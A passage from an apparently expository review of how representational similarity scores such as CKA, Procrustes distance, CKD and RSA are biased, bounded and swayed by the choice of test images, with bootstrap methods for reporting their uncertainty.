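The total variances are plain averages over images, and their plug-in estimates are unbiased. The plug-in estimate of the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values of Σ₁₂, is biased upward. If two layers are unrelated, every entry of the true Σ₁₂ is zero, but chance makes the entries in a sample slightly positive or negative. Singular values can't be negative, so these chance entries always produce a positive sum, and subtracting it makes the distance too small. Fitting a rotation to too few images causes the same bias.

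Pospisil and colleagues calculate the size of the effect for a case they chose to be difficult. Each layer has N units, and every unit responds to each image with +B or −B at random, independently of all the others. Each entry of the sample cross-covariance is then an average of M random signs, multiplied by B². Random matrix theory gives the typical singular values of such a table, and the error per unit comes to

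|estimated ρ² − ρ²| / N ≈ (16/3π) · B² · √(N/M)

when N is large and M is much larger still. Since no estimator guarantee can beat its own worst case, this is a lower bound on the worst-case error of the plug-in estimate. Simulations with normally distributed responses matched the formula closely at moderate sizes, such as 50 units.

The result is easier to interpret as a Procrustes cosine. The true cosine is 0, but the estimate is about 0.85 · √(N/M). The table compares this estimate with the plug-in CKA of unrelated layers, which is N/(N + M).

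| Images | Procrustes cosine, 100 units | Procrustes cosine, 2,048 units | Plug-in CKA, 2,048 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.002 |

The value of 0.38 is rough, because 10,000 images is only about five times the number of units. Part of the difference between the measures comes from scale, since CKA squares the singular values, which makes small numbers smaller. But switching from plug-in CKA to a plug-in shape distance does not eliminate the bias.

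The upper bound applies to any two layers whose root-mean-square response across units never exceeds B. With high probability,

|estimated ρ² − ρ²| / N ≤ 2B² · N · √log(2N) / √M + smaller terms

Both bounds fall as 1/√M, so quadrupling the number of images, M, halves them. Ignoring the logarithm, the upper bound grows in proportion to the number of units, N, and the lower bound in proportion to √N. Doubling the number of units therefore requires between two and four times as many images to guarantee the same error. Part of the gap between the bounds may come from the proof of the upper bound, which bounds the largest singular value of the sampling error and then treats all N singular values as if they were that large.

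The gap between the two bounds is large in practice. With 100 units and B = 1, the squared distance per unit can be at most 2. Bringing the error below 0.1 takes about 29,000 images according to the lower-bound formula and about 21 million according to the upper bound. Pospisil and colleagues did not plot error bars from their theorem, because with small samples the bars would extend far beyond the possible range of the score. Researchers can use the theorem to judge how many more images a wider layer will need, but it gives no useful margin of error for a typical sample.

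Their proof also shows why shape distances can agree closely from sample to sample and still all be too low. Replacing one image changes the sample nuclear norm by at most 2B²N/M, so the spread of the error per unit around its average does not grow with N. The upper bound on the average error does grow with N, so most of the error in a wide layer can be bias.

### Trading bias for variance

Pospisil and colleagues propose a second estimator that has less bias. Let λ₁, λ₂, … be the squared singular values of Σ₁₂. The nuclear norm is the sum of their square roots, which has no simple unbiased estimate. Sums of whole powers do:

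W_p = λ₁ᵖ + λ₂ᵖ + …

W₁ is the population HSIC, which one can estimate from pairs of different images. W₂ needs sets of four different images, W₃ sets of six, and so on. The method approximates the square root by a polynomial and estimates the nuclear norm as

γ₁W₁ + γ₂W₂ + … + γ_P W_P

where the γs are the coefficients of the polynomial. A polynomial with few terms fits the square root badly, especially near zero, and leaves a bias. Adding higher powers improves the fit, but the estimates of those powers are very noisy. The researcher sets a limit on the bias, and an optimisation routine finds the coefficients that give the smallest combination of worst-case squared bias and variance within that limit.

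Xiong and colleagues' proof that squared Procrustes distance has no unbiased estimator depends on the fact that no polynomial equals the square root exactly. In the construction described earlier for CKA, a unit of the second system shares the first system's response pattern with probability p. The squared Procrustes distance is then 2 − 2√p, which, like the true CKA, is not a polynomial in p.

The moment estimator comes with approximate confidence intervals that account for both its variance and its largest possible bias. In simulations, nominal 95% intervals missed the true value only 2.3% of the time, so they are somewhat wider than necessary.

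Pospisil and colleagues then tested both estimators on recordings of mouse visual cortex, where seven sets of neurons had responded to 2,800 natural images, each shown twice. The signals were so noisy that they kept only the 80 neurons with the clearest responses in each recording. They then set up comparisons where the true cosine was known. For a cosine of 0, they compared the responses of two groups of 40 neurons to different sets of 400 images. For a cosine of 1, they compared one group of 40 neurons' responses to the first and second showings of the same images.

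Neither estimator was accurate in both tests. The moment estimator was close to correct when the true similarity was 0 but too low when it was 1, where its intervals covered nearly the whole possible range. The plug-in estimate was too high when the true similarity was 0 and close to correct when it was 1. For two different groups of neurons, whose true similarity was unknown, the moment estimator gave about 0.5 with 400 images, but the intervals ran from 0 to 1. With all 2,800 images, they narrowed to roughly 0.25 to 0.75. An interval that reflects the uncertainty is more useful than a precise but biased number, though one this wide would not settle many scientific questions.

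Artificial networks made a better test because the researchers could measure the true similarity almost exactly, using 432,064 ImageNet photographs. They compared two trained versions of ResNet-50, an image classifier, using 100 randomly chosen units from the penultimate layer of each. With small samples, the plug-in estimate of similarity was up to three times too high, and it fell slowly as they added images. The moment estimator had little bias even at the smallest sample sizes, but it varied more from sample to sample.

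The plug-in bias also depended on the choice of units. Across 1,000 random choices of 100 units, with 50 images each time, the bias tended to be smaller when the units had more effective dimensions (a correlation of −0.31). For plug-in CKA between unrelated layers, the bias instead grows with the number of effective dimensions. Either way, when many networks are compared on few images without correction, differences in effective dimension can look like differences in similarity.

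### Centred kernel distance

CKD avoids both the rotation and the division. Let k̄(x, x′) be the inner product of one layer's centred responses to images x and x′, divided by the number of units, and let l̄(x, x′) be the same quantity for the other layer. CKD² is the average squared difference between the two over independent pairs of images:

CKD² = E[ ( k̄(x,x′) − l̄(x,x′) )² ] = HSIC(K, K) + HSIC(L, L) − 2 HSIC(K, L)

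This distance predates the work of Xiong and colleagues, who credit earlier research with showing that it equals the average difference between the signals that linear decoders would read from the two systems over random tasks. It is also proportional to a distance between RDMs, provided the RDMs contain squared Euclidean distances and have centred rows and columns. The results of Xiong and colleagues therefore extend to that version of RSA, but not to the usual one with Spearman correlation.

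Each HSIC value has an unbiased estimator, so their sum does too. Xiong and colleagues use the corrected estimator of Song and colleagues for the term that compares the two systems. For the two self-comparisons, they use the version from Chun and colleagues that also skips pairs of the same unit. The result is a U-statistic in which every term involves four images and two units from each system.

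Their main theorem bounds its variance. If Nₓ and N_y are the numbers of units sampled from the two systems, then

variance ≤ C · ( CKD² · e + e² ), where e = 1/M + 1/Nₓ + 1/N_y

The bound has two parts, which come from counting collisions, meaning images or units shared by two terms of the average. Two terms share exactly one image with probability at most 16/M, and exactly one unit of a given system with probability at most 4/N. Each such collision contributes an amount proportional to CKD², which gives the first part of the bound. Two or more collisions are rarer, with probability proportional to e², but their contribution does not shrink as the systems become more alike. In the degenerate case, where CKD is zero, only the e² part remains, so the typical error falls in proportion to e instead of its square root.

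Suppose a researcher samples 500 units from each system. The last column below shows the typical error relative to the error with 100 images, if the CKD² · e part dominates.

| Images | e | Relative typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.014 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 0.0041 | 0.54 |

Going from 100 to 1,000 images removes 40% of the error. The next 9,000 images remove only a tenth of the remaining error, because nearly all of e now comes from the units. With 1,000 images, doubling the units to 1,000 per system would lower e to 0.003 and the relative error to 0.46. This is why Xiong and colleagues advise keeping the number of images close to the number of units, unless one costs much more to collect than the other.

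The advice to stop at M = N applies only when the recorded units are a sample. When a researcher compares two particular artificial layers and records every unit, the terms in Nₓ and N_y disappear and the error keeps falling with more images.

Xiong and colleagues emphasise that e does not include the dimension of the space of images. Many statistical problems, such as predicting a unit's response to every possible photograph, become exponentially harder as that dimension grows. CKD is easier to estimate because it needs only averages over the images in the sample. The contrast with shape distance arises partly because the two groups treat units differently. Pospisil and colleagues take the units as given, so each extra unit adds a dimension in which the rotation can fit noise. Xiong and colleagues treat units as draws from a larger population, which means that extra units provide more information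 about that population.

The constant C is another matter. The proof gives

variance ≤ 16q · CKD² · e + 65,536 · q² · e²

where q is the largest value, over all images, of the average fourth power of a unit's deviation from its own mean response. With q = 1, CKD² can be at most 4. For 1,000 images and 500 units per system, the second part of the bound alone allows a standard deviation of 1.3, which is nearly a third of that range. Xiong and colleagues made no attempt to sharpen the constant and expect the best one to be much smaller. For actual error bars they recommend a bootstrap that redraws images and units together. Even that becomes unreliable when CKD is at or near zero, where they suggest a permutation test instead. As with shape distance, the theorem is more useful for planning a study than for reporting its uncertainty.

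### Tests of the variance formula

The formula predicts that on a chart of variance against the numbers of images and units, the lines of equal variance will be L-shaped, because adding more of one stops reducing the variance once the other is the limiting factor. Xiong and colleagues looked for this pattern in three kinds of system.

They first tested random one-layer networks, for which they could calculate the true CKD, using random points on spheres in 10, 100 or 1,000 dimensions as inputs. The variance stayed within the predicted rate. With large samples, the variance relative to CKD² was lower in high dimensions, because the true CKD was smaller there, which brought the estimator closer to its fast, degenerate regime. The lines of equal variance also straightened in high dimensions, as if the variance fell with the product of M and N. This is faster than the bound requires, so it is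 consistent with the theorem, but it shows that the lines are not always L-shaped at these sample sizes.

The next test used small convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, with different amounts of random noise injected into their layers. The researchers estimated CKD between the networks on ImageNet test photographs and on a separate set of 8,233 images of single objects against a white background. The variance of the estimates fell in much the same way on both sets. This supports the claim that the rate at which it falls does not depend on the image source, although the networks had only seven convolutional layers and were trained for only two passes through the data, and both sets consist of photographs of natural objects or scenes.

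The biological data were recordings from two macaques that had seen 22,248 images once each. The L-shaped pattern appeared for V1, V4 and IT, in comparisons within and between animals and between different regions. It also held when the images were only of animals or only of foods. Dividing by the estimated distance removed most of the differences in variance between regions.

If noise is independent across neurons, the CKD estimator remains unbiased even when each image is shown only once, so single showings are a sensible use of recording time. If neurons share noise, the estimate is biased, and adding more images or neurons does not remove the bias. Xiong and colleagues give a modified estimator that removes it but needs two showings of each image.

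In the same experiments, HSIC behaved like CKD, but the way CKA's variance depended on the numbers of images and units differed widely between random networks, trained networks and monkey recordings. The division in CKA is the likely reason, since it requires accurate estimates of each system's overall scale as well as of what the systems share. This is some of the best evidence for preferring distances whose error can be bounded, because it suggests that a researcher cannot reliably predict how much a larger sample will improve CKA's precision. It does not establish that CKA has a larger error than CKD, because the two scores have different units and an irregular variance can still be small.

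### What a distance without division costs

CKD depends on the overall size of the responses. If a researcher doubles every response in a layer and compares it with the original, linear CKA and the Procrustes cosine both equal 1. But the Gram entries of the doubled layer are four times as large, so CKD² is nine times the layer's HSIC with itself. Two networks that arrange images identically can therefore have a large CKD. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that many researchers will consider this a defect, and they leave a normalised version to future work. Dividing by an estimated size would bring back the ratio that makes CKA hard to analyse.

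The same property makes CKD sensitive to dominant images. For the two one-unit layers in the earlier worked example, the plug-in CKD² is 15.7 with all five images and 2.0 without the fifth. If both layers responded to the fifth image with 1000 instead of 10, CKD² would rise to about 255,000, while linear CKA would be almost exactly 1. CKD² would rise because the layers differ slightly on the other four images, and pairing those images with the fifth multiplies each difference by the large response to the fifth.

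Dominant images also weaken the guarantee because they increase q, which appears in both parts of the bound. Xiong and colleagues point out that rescaling all responses to lie between 0 and 1 keeps q at most 1, but it also shrinks CKD² by the same factor as q, so the relative error, which depends on their ratio, stays the same. A few images with far larger responses than the rest can make the bound very loose, even though the dimension of the images does not appear in it.

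Unbiased estimates may also fail to be valid distances. Like debiased CKA, an unbiased estimate of a squared distance can be negative, and a set of such estimates can violate the triangle inequality. Xiong and colleagues repair the estimates by arranging the HSIC values for all pairs of systems in a table and setting its negative eigenvalues to zero. The repaired table is never further from the true one than the original, measured by the sum of squared differences between entries. It also gives each system exact coordinates in ordinary Euclidean space, which clustering and regression methods can use directly. However, the repair makes the distances slightly biased.

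Xiong and colleagues chose CKD because its mathematics is tractable, and they say they are not promoting it as better than other measures. They agree with Klabunde and colleagues that researchers should use several measures together. Their theorem, like the one for shape distance, assumes that the test images are independent draws from a single source, and it bounds how far an estimate can be from the population value for that source. In the macaque recordings, CKD itself appeared to differ between animal and food images, so a researcher who estimated both values precisely would still have to decide which images to use.

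## The case that the chosen images decide the score

Neither a better estimator nor a larger sample can reconcile scores computed on images from different sources. On this view, a similarity score describes two layers on a particular set of images, so nobody should quote it as a fact about the layers alone. Supporters of this view would focus on choosing the images and finding out which ones produce the score.

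### How CKA weights a layer's components

A layer's principal components are the perpendicular directions along which its responses vary most, second most, and so on. For component i of the first layer, let λᵢ be the variance along that direction, and let uᵢ list the positions of the M images along it, scaled so that the list has length 1. Let μⱼ and vⱼ be the same quantities for the second layer. Nguyen and colleagues use this form of linear CKA:

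CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / ( √(Σᵢ λᵢ²) · √(Σⱼ μⱼ²) )

The term (uᵢ · vⱼ)² is 1 if the two components order and space the images identically, and 0 if they are uncorrelated. CKA weights each term in proportion to the product of the two components' variances. If the first component accounts for nearly all the variance in both layers, the other terms are negligible and CKA reduces to (u₁ · v₁)², the squared cosine between the two first components.

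The Procrustes cosine is computed from the same quantities but adds up singular values without squaring them. Suppose the first component in each of two layers holds 90% of the variance and ten smaller components hold 1% each. The layers might share only the first component or only the ten smaller ones, with everything else uncorrelated.

| What the layers share | Linear CKA | Procrustes cosine |
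|---|---|---|
| The first component only | 0.999 | 0.90 |
| The ten small components only | 0.001 | 0.10 |

The Procrustes cosine matches the share of variance on which the layers agree, while CKA is close to either 0 or 1. A component that holds almost all the variance still dominates both measures, because the Procrustes cosine then reduces to the unsquared cosine between the first components.

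Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) observed this weighting in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*. They adjusted random data step by step to raise its similarity to a reference dataset. When the reference had one strong and one weak component, the adjusted data reproduced the weak one at a much lower score under Procrustes than under CKA. When the two components had about equal variance, the adjusted data reproduced both under either measure.

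They then used monkey recordings as the reference. For one recording, the adjusted data came close to a CKA of 1, yet a decoder still recovered less information about the monkey's task from them than from the recording. The score at which the adjusted data carried most of the task information also differed between recordings, from about 0.5 to about 0.8 for a rescaled Procrustes angle. So even with the same measure, a score of 0.6 can be good on one dataset and poor on another.

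### How rare images can dominate a component

A component can hold most of the variance because all the images spread out along it, or because a few images lie very far out. In the second case, those few images determine the score, as in the earlier five-image example. This can happen at any sample size.

To see how few images it takes, suppose two layers respond to ordinary images with a typical length of 1, spread evenly over 100 directions, and that the layers are unrelated on those images. A rare kind of image also pushes each layer 30 units along one further direction. The population values are then:

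| Share of rare images | Linear CKA | Procrustes cosine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

At 1 in 1,000, the layers have nothing in common on 99.9% of images and score 0.99.

These are population values, so a larger sample only makes them more certain. Smaller samples have a different problem, which is that they often miss the rare images. If 1 in 10,000 images is rare, about 90% of 1,000-image samples contain none, and plug-in CKA comes out at about 0.09, all of it bias. Most of the remaining samples contain one, which raises the score to 0.99. Debiased CKA leaves out comparisons of an image with itself, so it reflects the shared push only if the sample contains at least two rare images, which happens about once in 200 samples. The other 199 scores cluster near 0, so a researcher who saw them would conclude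 that the estimate was precise, even though the population value is 0.45.

### Background colours and blocks of similar layers

Nguyen and colleagues found dominant images in ordinary image classifiers. Earlier work had computed linear CKA between every pair of layers within one network and plotted the scores as a heatmap. In very deep or very wide networks, the heatmap contained a large bright square, or block, where a long run of consecutive layers looked nearly identical. The layers in such a block shared a first principal component that explained most of the variance. But retraining the same network design from different random weights produced a block that bore little resemblance to the old one.

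To identify the shared component, they measured how far each test image lay along it. Most images had small values, but a separate group had values orders of magnitude larger than the median. In one run of ResNet-164, a deep classifier they had trained on CIFAR-10, the images in this group all had blue backgrounds. In another ResNet-164 run, the images had white backgrounds. In networks trained on Patch Camelyon, a collection of tissue scans, the group could share a clear pink background or large dark spots.

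Removing the 10% of images furthest along the component erased the block in all three ResNet-164 runs they examined, and in one run removing 1% was enough. They used the debiased minibatch estimator on the full test set, so neither the bias of plug-in CKA nor a shortage of images explains the blocks.

A further experiment linked the effect to colour itself. The researchers made plain coloured squares by repeating an image's top-left pixel over the whole frame. In the run with blue dominant images, a blue square produced larger activations than the photograph it came from, while a white square produced much smaller ones. The pattern was reversed in the run with white dominant images.

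This explains the puzzle about different training runs. Suppose 10% of the test images dominate one network and a different 10% dominate another. If each network's first component only separates its own dominant images from the rest, the two components have a correlation of −0.11, and CKA between the networks is about 0.01. The score would hardly change even if the networks responded identically to the other 80% of the images.

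Changing the kernel doesn't solve the problem. Nguyen and colleagues also tried CKA with a cosine kernel and with a radial basis function kernel, in which the similarity of two images decreases with the distance between them. Linear CKA gave the strongest blocks, but removing the dominant images eliminated the blocks with every kernel. However, the evidence comes mostly from networks that are large for their training data. Smaller networks trained on CIFAR-10 had neither blocks nor dominant images.

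### What happens when one group of responses moves

In Nguyen and colleagues' networks, dominant images raise the score between layers that share them and lower it between networks that don't. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, give a formula for the fall. They copy a layer's table of responses, keep a subset of the images where it is, and move all the other images a distance c in one direction. As c grows, linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches

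ρ/(1 − ρ) · ( ‖m‖² / average ‖x‖² ) · √γ

Here ρ is the share of images that did not move, m is their average response, ‖x‖² is averaged over all images, and γ is the participation ratio, the effective number of dimensions defined earlier. All responses are measured relative to the layer's overall average.

The most striking case has a single outlier. Centring removes any shift shared by all images, so moving one image away from the rest has the same effect as moving the rest away from it, and ρ becomes 1/M. With 10,000 images, 100 effective dimensions and an outlier whose original response had typical length, the limit is 0.001, even though the two tables agree exactly on the other 9,999 images.

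The Procrustes cosine does little better in this example, with a limit of 0.01. RSA with Spearman correlation stays close to 1, because the outlier affects only 9,999 of about 50 million distances and using ranks limits the influence of each. RSA is less robust when many images move. If half of them do, about half of all distances become the largest in the table, and the RSA score falls too.

A move of this kind need not affect what the network does. It leaves the next layer's output unchanged if that layer's weights are perpendicular to the direction of movement. Davari and colleagues also prove that two groups of images separated by a flat boundary can be moved apart so that the same boundary still separates them with the same margins, while CKA falls as the formula predicts. A classifier that used this boundary would make the same decisions before and after the move.

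The construction also shows that the score can depend heavily on which images a researcher picks. If the test set contains only images that moved, or only images that stayed, centring removes the shift, and CKA, RSA and the Procrustes cosine all equal 1. A test set that mixes the two groups can bring CKA close to 0. The theorem concerns an artificial change of unlimited size, so we can't infer from it how often trained networks differ in this way. The training runs with blue and white backgrounds are the best evidence that some do.

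### Similarity inherited from the images

Even without extreme responses, two layers can also look alike because both preserve relationships already present between the images. If each unit in a layer takes a random weighted sum of the pixels, the average product of the responses to any two images, taken over many units, is proportional to the inner product of the images themselves. The layer's Gram matrix is therefore nearly a scaled copy of the Gram matrix of the raw pixels. A second layer with different random weights produces nearly the same copy, so CKA between the two layers is close to 1. Debiasing won't lower this value because it is the population value.

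In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues demonstrate the effect with ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the networks above. They made two random networks by adding heavy noise to every weight of a trained one. CKA between the first layers of these two networks was 0.99 on 20 images from CIFAR-10. CKA was only 0.95 between a network trained on the ImageNet photographs and a version of it fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, although that pair ought to have more in common. They used the plug-in formula, so with 20 images some of the 0.99 may be ordinary upward bias.

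Their remedy is to subtract the part of each Gram matrix that the pixels can predict. If K₀ is the Gram matrix of the raw images, they replace K with

K′ = K − αK₀, where α = Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ K₀ᵢⱼ / Σᵢⱼ K₀ᵢⱼ²

This α is the coefficient from a regression of the entries of K on the entries of K₀. They treat the second layer the same way. The subtraction can leave a table that no set of responses could produce, so they set its negative eigenvalues to zero and rescale it before computing CKA. For RSA, they apply the regression to distances and then take the Spearman correlation, which does not require this adjustment. On the 20 images, the corrected CKA was 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the trained pair, which reverses the order.

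In a larger test, Cui and colleagues compared 50 pairs of random networks with 50 related pairs, in which one network was trained on ImageNet and the other on CIFAR-10. They counted a related pair as detected if its score exceeded the upper end of the range that covered 95% of the random pairs. Averaged over all blocks, the correction raised the detection rate from 0.24 to 0.50 for CKA and from 0.02 to 0.25 for RSA. The largest gain came in the third and fourth blocks, where ordinary CKA detected none of the related pairs and corrected CKA detected all of them. Neither measure detected any in the last four blocks, with or without the correction, perhaps because the two datasets contain different classes and the late layers really do differ.

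The correction assumes that pixel similarity contributes linearly to layer similarity, and Cui and colleagues report that adding nonlinear terms did not improve the fit. But pixels capture only some of the structure in a test set. Two photographs of dogs in different poses may have little in common pixel by pixel, so a set of half dogs and half cars will still produce agreement between any two networks that separate dogs from cars. The regression also removes any pixel relationships that a network preserves because they are useful for its task.

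### Equivalent layers that score as different

Structure in the images can also lower scores. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) studies image sources in which some transformation, such as rotation, turns every image into another equally likely one. Its simplest model has four units that respond to an input angle. Each unit's response falls off as the cosine of the distance from its preferred angle and is zero beyond 90 degrees. The preferred angles are 90 degrees apart, and the first can fall at any angle φ. For every φ, a suitable linear readout recovers the input angle perfectly.

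The Gram matrix nevertheless depends on φ. For test angles of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, each angle's inner product with itself is 1, and its inner product with each neighbour is sin φ · cos φ. The inner product between neighbours is 0 when φ = 0 and 0.5 when φ = 45 degrees. After centring, linear CKA between the layers with these two values of φ is 0.82.

Turning all four test angles by 22.5 degrees changes the inner product between neighbours to 0.35 in both layers. The Gram matrices are then equal, and CKA is exactly 1. The layers, the number of test items and the spacing between the items are the same as before. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth make the general point that a finite choice of test items can hide or exaggerate the dependence on φ.

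To look for the same effect in networks that learn from images, they trained 1,000 autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input, on 180 rotated versions of a single handwritten Japanese character. Independent training runs settled on different starting positions. In the runs they analysed, which had 15 active units each, CKA between two networks fell steeply as the difference in starting position grew (a correlation of −0.91). The accuracy of the reproduced images had no clear relation to the starting position (a correlation of 0.03).

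Cui and colleagues' regression doesn't remove this effect. Rotating the source doesn't change the pixel Gram matrix, so the regression subtracts the same matrix from both layers and the difference between them remains.

It is uncertain how much this matters for photographs. In the simple model with tuning of fixed width, the dependence on φ shrinks with the square of the number of units, so it matters in a large network only if the effective number of units is small. Training can reduce that number. In some simulations 15 units collapsed onto four directions, and in others a penalty on activity silenced all but four units. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also found that CKA varied with rotation in three standard pretrained vision models, but they present this only as proof that the effect can occur. They write that the dependence can be "either a bug or a feature". Object recognition probably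 doesn't treat all orientations alike, and if so, the difference between two layers may matter for the task.

### Images chosen to separate models

If the choice of images has this much influence, a researcher can use it deliberately. In *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli*, Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022) wanted to know which of six networks best matched human judgements of how different two faces look. All six used the VGG-16 design but had learned different tasks, such as identifying faces, classifying objects, or recovering the settings of the graphics program that had drawn a face. On typical faces, such networks tend to predict much the same judgements.

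The researchers therefore generated faces on which the networks disagreed. They treated each network in turn as the truth, using its distances between faces as simulated human data. They then tested how well these data were predicted by the other five networks and by a second copy of the same network, trained from different random starting weights. A set of faces scored higher the more the copy outperformed the best of the other five. Because the drawing program and the networks were differentiable, the researchers could calculate how a small change to each face would affect the score and adjust the faces step by step to raise it.

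They compared this set with two others of the same size. One was 144 random faces in 72 pairs. The other was a systematic set, whose pairs ranged evenly from identical to as different as possible. Thirty people judged each set.

No network predicted human judgements of the random or systematic faces significantly better than all the others. The network that recovered the graphics settings beat the other five on the controversial faces, and again on a second set that the researchers generated from a different starting point. Human judgements of the systematic faces were very consistent, and all six networks came close to the best possible score on them. A researcher who had used only that set might have concluded that the training task made little difference.

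Golan and colleagues acknowledge that the winning network had an advantage because it had trained on faces from the same program that generated the test faces. They also caution against reading the scores as absolute benchmarks, and call controversial images a "magnifying glass" for differences between models. A set of these images can show which network is closer to human judgement, but it makes networks look less alike than they would on ordinary faces because the procedure optimises for differences between them.

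### Agreement image by image

Hosseini and colleagues took a related approach in 2024, but selected existing items instead of generating new ones. They sorted a fixed set into items on which artificial models agreed and items on which the models disagreed. The models also diverged from human brain responses on the items where they disagreed most with one another. A researcher who happened to choose high-agreement items would therefore tend to find that models resemble both one another and the brain.

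Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, object that these labels depend on the other items in the set, so the same item can count as high-agreement in one set and low-agreement in another. For CKA, centring alone can cause this, because replacing the other images changes the average subtracted from each response.

Their alternative is to align all the models first. Using one set of images, they rotate each model's responses onto a common average, recompute the average, and repeat until the average stabilizes. They then apply the fixed rotations to new images and score each image by the average cosine similarity between the models' responses to it. A new image's score doesn't depend on the other new images, but it still depends on the images used to determine the rotations.

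In a pool of 21 image classifiers shown the ImageNet validation photographs, models agreed most on clear, typical examples of a category and least on cluttered, ambiguous or unusual ones. The pattern was much the same whichever models were in the pool. Images that divided convolutional networks also tended to divide transformers, and the same was true of small and large models. Scores from untrained networks were largely unrelated to those from trained ones, so the pattern comes from learning.

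Many test sets contain tidy photographs of single objects, and Saha and colleagues' evidence suggests that trained models agree most on these images. Their score can't be converted into CKA, however. A set of only typical images could even have a low CKA, because centring removes what the images share and leaves only the smaller differences between them.

### Whether to remove dominant images

Defenders of the ordinary score have a good reply, partly from the same researchers. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the blocks arise from "real and simple dataset statistics", not from noise. The network responds to a blue background with enormous activations that persist through many layers. A score computed without the blue images is correct for the remaining images, but it measures something different. Someone who wants to know what makes up most of the variance in a layer should keep the dominant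 images in. Someone who wants to know whether two networks arrange ordinary photographs alike has good reason to take them out, or to report the score both ways.

It is less clear whether the dominant responses matter to the network's performance. Nguyen and colleagues trained networks with a penalty on any layer whose first component explained more than 20% of its variance. The blocks disappeared and accuracy did not fall; it rose slightly on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with more classes. Varying the colours of the training images also weakened the blocks. So a network can do the task without dominant images, but the large responses may still serve a purpose in networks that have them. The researchers also warn that each change to training may have had other effects.

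The reply is weaker when someone applies the score to other images. If a CKA of 0.99 depends on one photograph in a thousand, it is accurate for that image source but may not hold for a source with no such photographs. The block pattern in CKA between the layers of a CIFAR-10 network persisted on mildly altered photographs but changed substantially on tissue scans.

Removing the dominant images is circular, because researchers have to look at the responses to find them, so the results determine the sample. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, the dominant images also differed from one training run to the next, so a comparison of two runs would have to leave out the dominant images from both. A rule based on the images themselves, such as equal numbers of each background colour, avoids the circularity, but only if the researcher already knows that background colour matters.

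## The case for treating images as a random sample and reporting uncertainty

Even with a corrected estimator and a suitable source of images, a researcher has only one sample from that source. A different thousand photographs would give a different score with any measure. Supporters of this view therefore want every score to come with an uncertainty interval and claims about two layers to hold for images outside the test set.

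Schütt and colleagues argue for treating images as a random sample and reporting uncertainty in RSA comparisons between models and brains. They allow for exceptions, such as a study of how motor cortex represents finger movements, which tested all five fingers and so had nothing further to generalise to. This exception doesn't apply to natural images, because no study can test them all.

### The image bootstrap

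The bootstrap estimates how much a score would vary between samples by treating the one available sample as if it were the whole source. For a CKA or RSA score, it works as follows:

1. Compute the score on all M images.
2. Draw M images at random from the sample, putting each one back after drawing it. Some images will come up several times and others not at all.
3. Take the corresponding rows from both layers' tables, build new Gram matrices or RDMs, and compute the score again.
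4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 1,000 times.
5. Use the standard deviation of these scores as the standard error. For a 95% interval, take either the middle 95% of the scores or about two standard errors on each side of the original score.

The networks don't have to run again, because every step reuses the recorded responses. Redrawing whole images matters because redrawing single entries of the RDM would ignore the dependence between them and make the interval far too narrow.

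Schütt and colleagues prefer the standard error to the percentile method, because the tails of the bootstrap distribution take many more repetitions to estimate and are unreliable in small samples. They give the example of five subjects whose RDMs all correlate positively with a model's. The average correlation is then positive in every bootstrap sample, so the percentile method gives a significant result at any significance level.

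### Images drawn twice

A bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the original images, and the remaining draws are repeats. When an image appears twice, the distance between its two copies is zero in both RDMs, so the two match on that entry regardless of what the layers represent. Schütt and colleagues exclude these entries from the comparison.

On average, repeats account for 1/M of the entries. With 40 images and two unrelated layers, keeping the repeats would raise the average Spearman correlation from 0 to about 0.07. A Pearson correlation, which uses the distances themselves instead of their ranks, can rise much more. If the other distances vary by only 10% around their mean, as they may in layers with many dimensions, the average Pearson correlation would rise to about 0.7.

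CKA has the same problem. Debiased CKA leaves out the diagonal of the Gram matrix, but bootstrap samples repeat images, which puts about as many self-comparisons in other cells. With 1,000 images and two unrelated layers of 2,048 independent units each, debiased CKA is about 0, but its bootstrap average is about 0.67. Plug-in CKA is 0.67, and its bootstrap average is about 0.80. A percentile interval would exclude the correct value of 0 in both cases. The remedy for RSA should largely work for debiased CKA too, if one sets to zero every cell whose row and column hold the same image.

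*When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) takes another approach for a score that measures how closely generated images resemble real ones and is also biased in small samples. It makes 15,823 draws for each bootstrap sample, so that each contains about 10,000 distinct images, the same number used for the original score. With CKA or RSA, however, repeated images would still be compared with themselves.

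Bootstrap error bars can be very narrow around a biased score. In *Architecture-Dependent Fusion Pathways in MLLMs* (2026), researchers computed CKA between the visual and textual representations inside Cambrian, a model that processes both images and text. From a pool of 5,000 image–text pairs, they drew 1,000 samples of each of four sizes, with replacement. At layer 15 they found:

| Pairs drawn | Average CKA | Reported standard error |
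|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.384 | 0.0013 |
| 1,000 | 0.362 | 0.0011 |
| 2,000 | 0.349 | 0.0008 |
| 5,000 | 0.341 | 0.0004 |

The average falls by 0.043, more than thirty times the largest standard error. The paper uses the 5,000-pair average as its reference and notes that it is not the population value. The averages fall almost linearly as the share of self-comparisons in the sample shrinks, as expected for plug-in CKA. Extending that line to a share of zero gives about 0.33, so even the reference is probably about 0.01 too high.

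### Subsets and disjoint halves

A researcher can estimate a score's standard error by repeatedly drawing m of the M images without replacement, which avoids repeated images within a draw, and computing the score each time. Scores from these subsets vary more than full-sample scores would because the subsets are smaller, but less than scores from fresh samples of size m would because the subsets overlap. If the score's error falls as 1/√M, multiplying the standard deviation of the subset scores by √(m/(M − m)) corrects for both effects and gives the standard error for the full sample.

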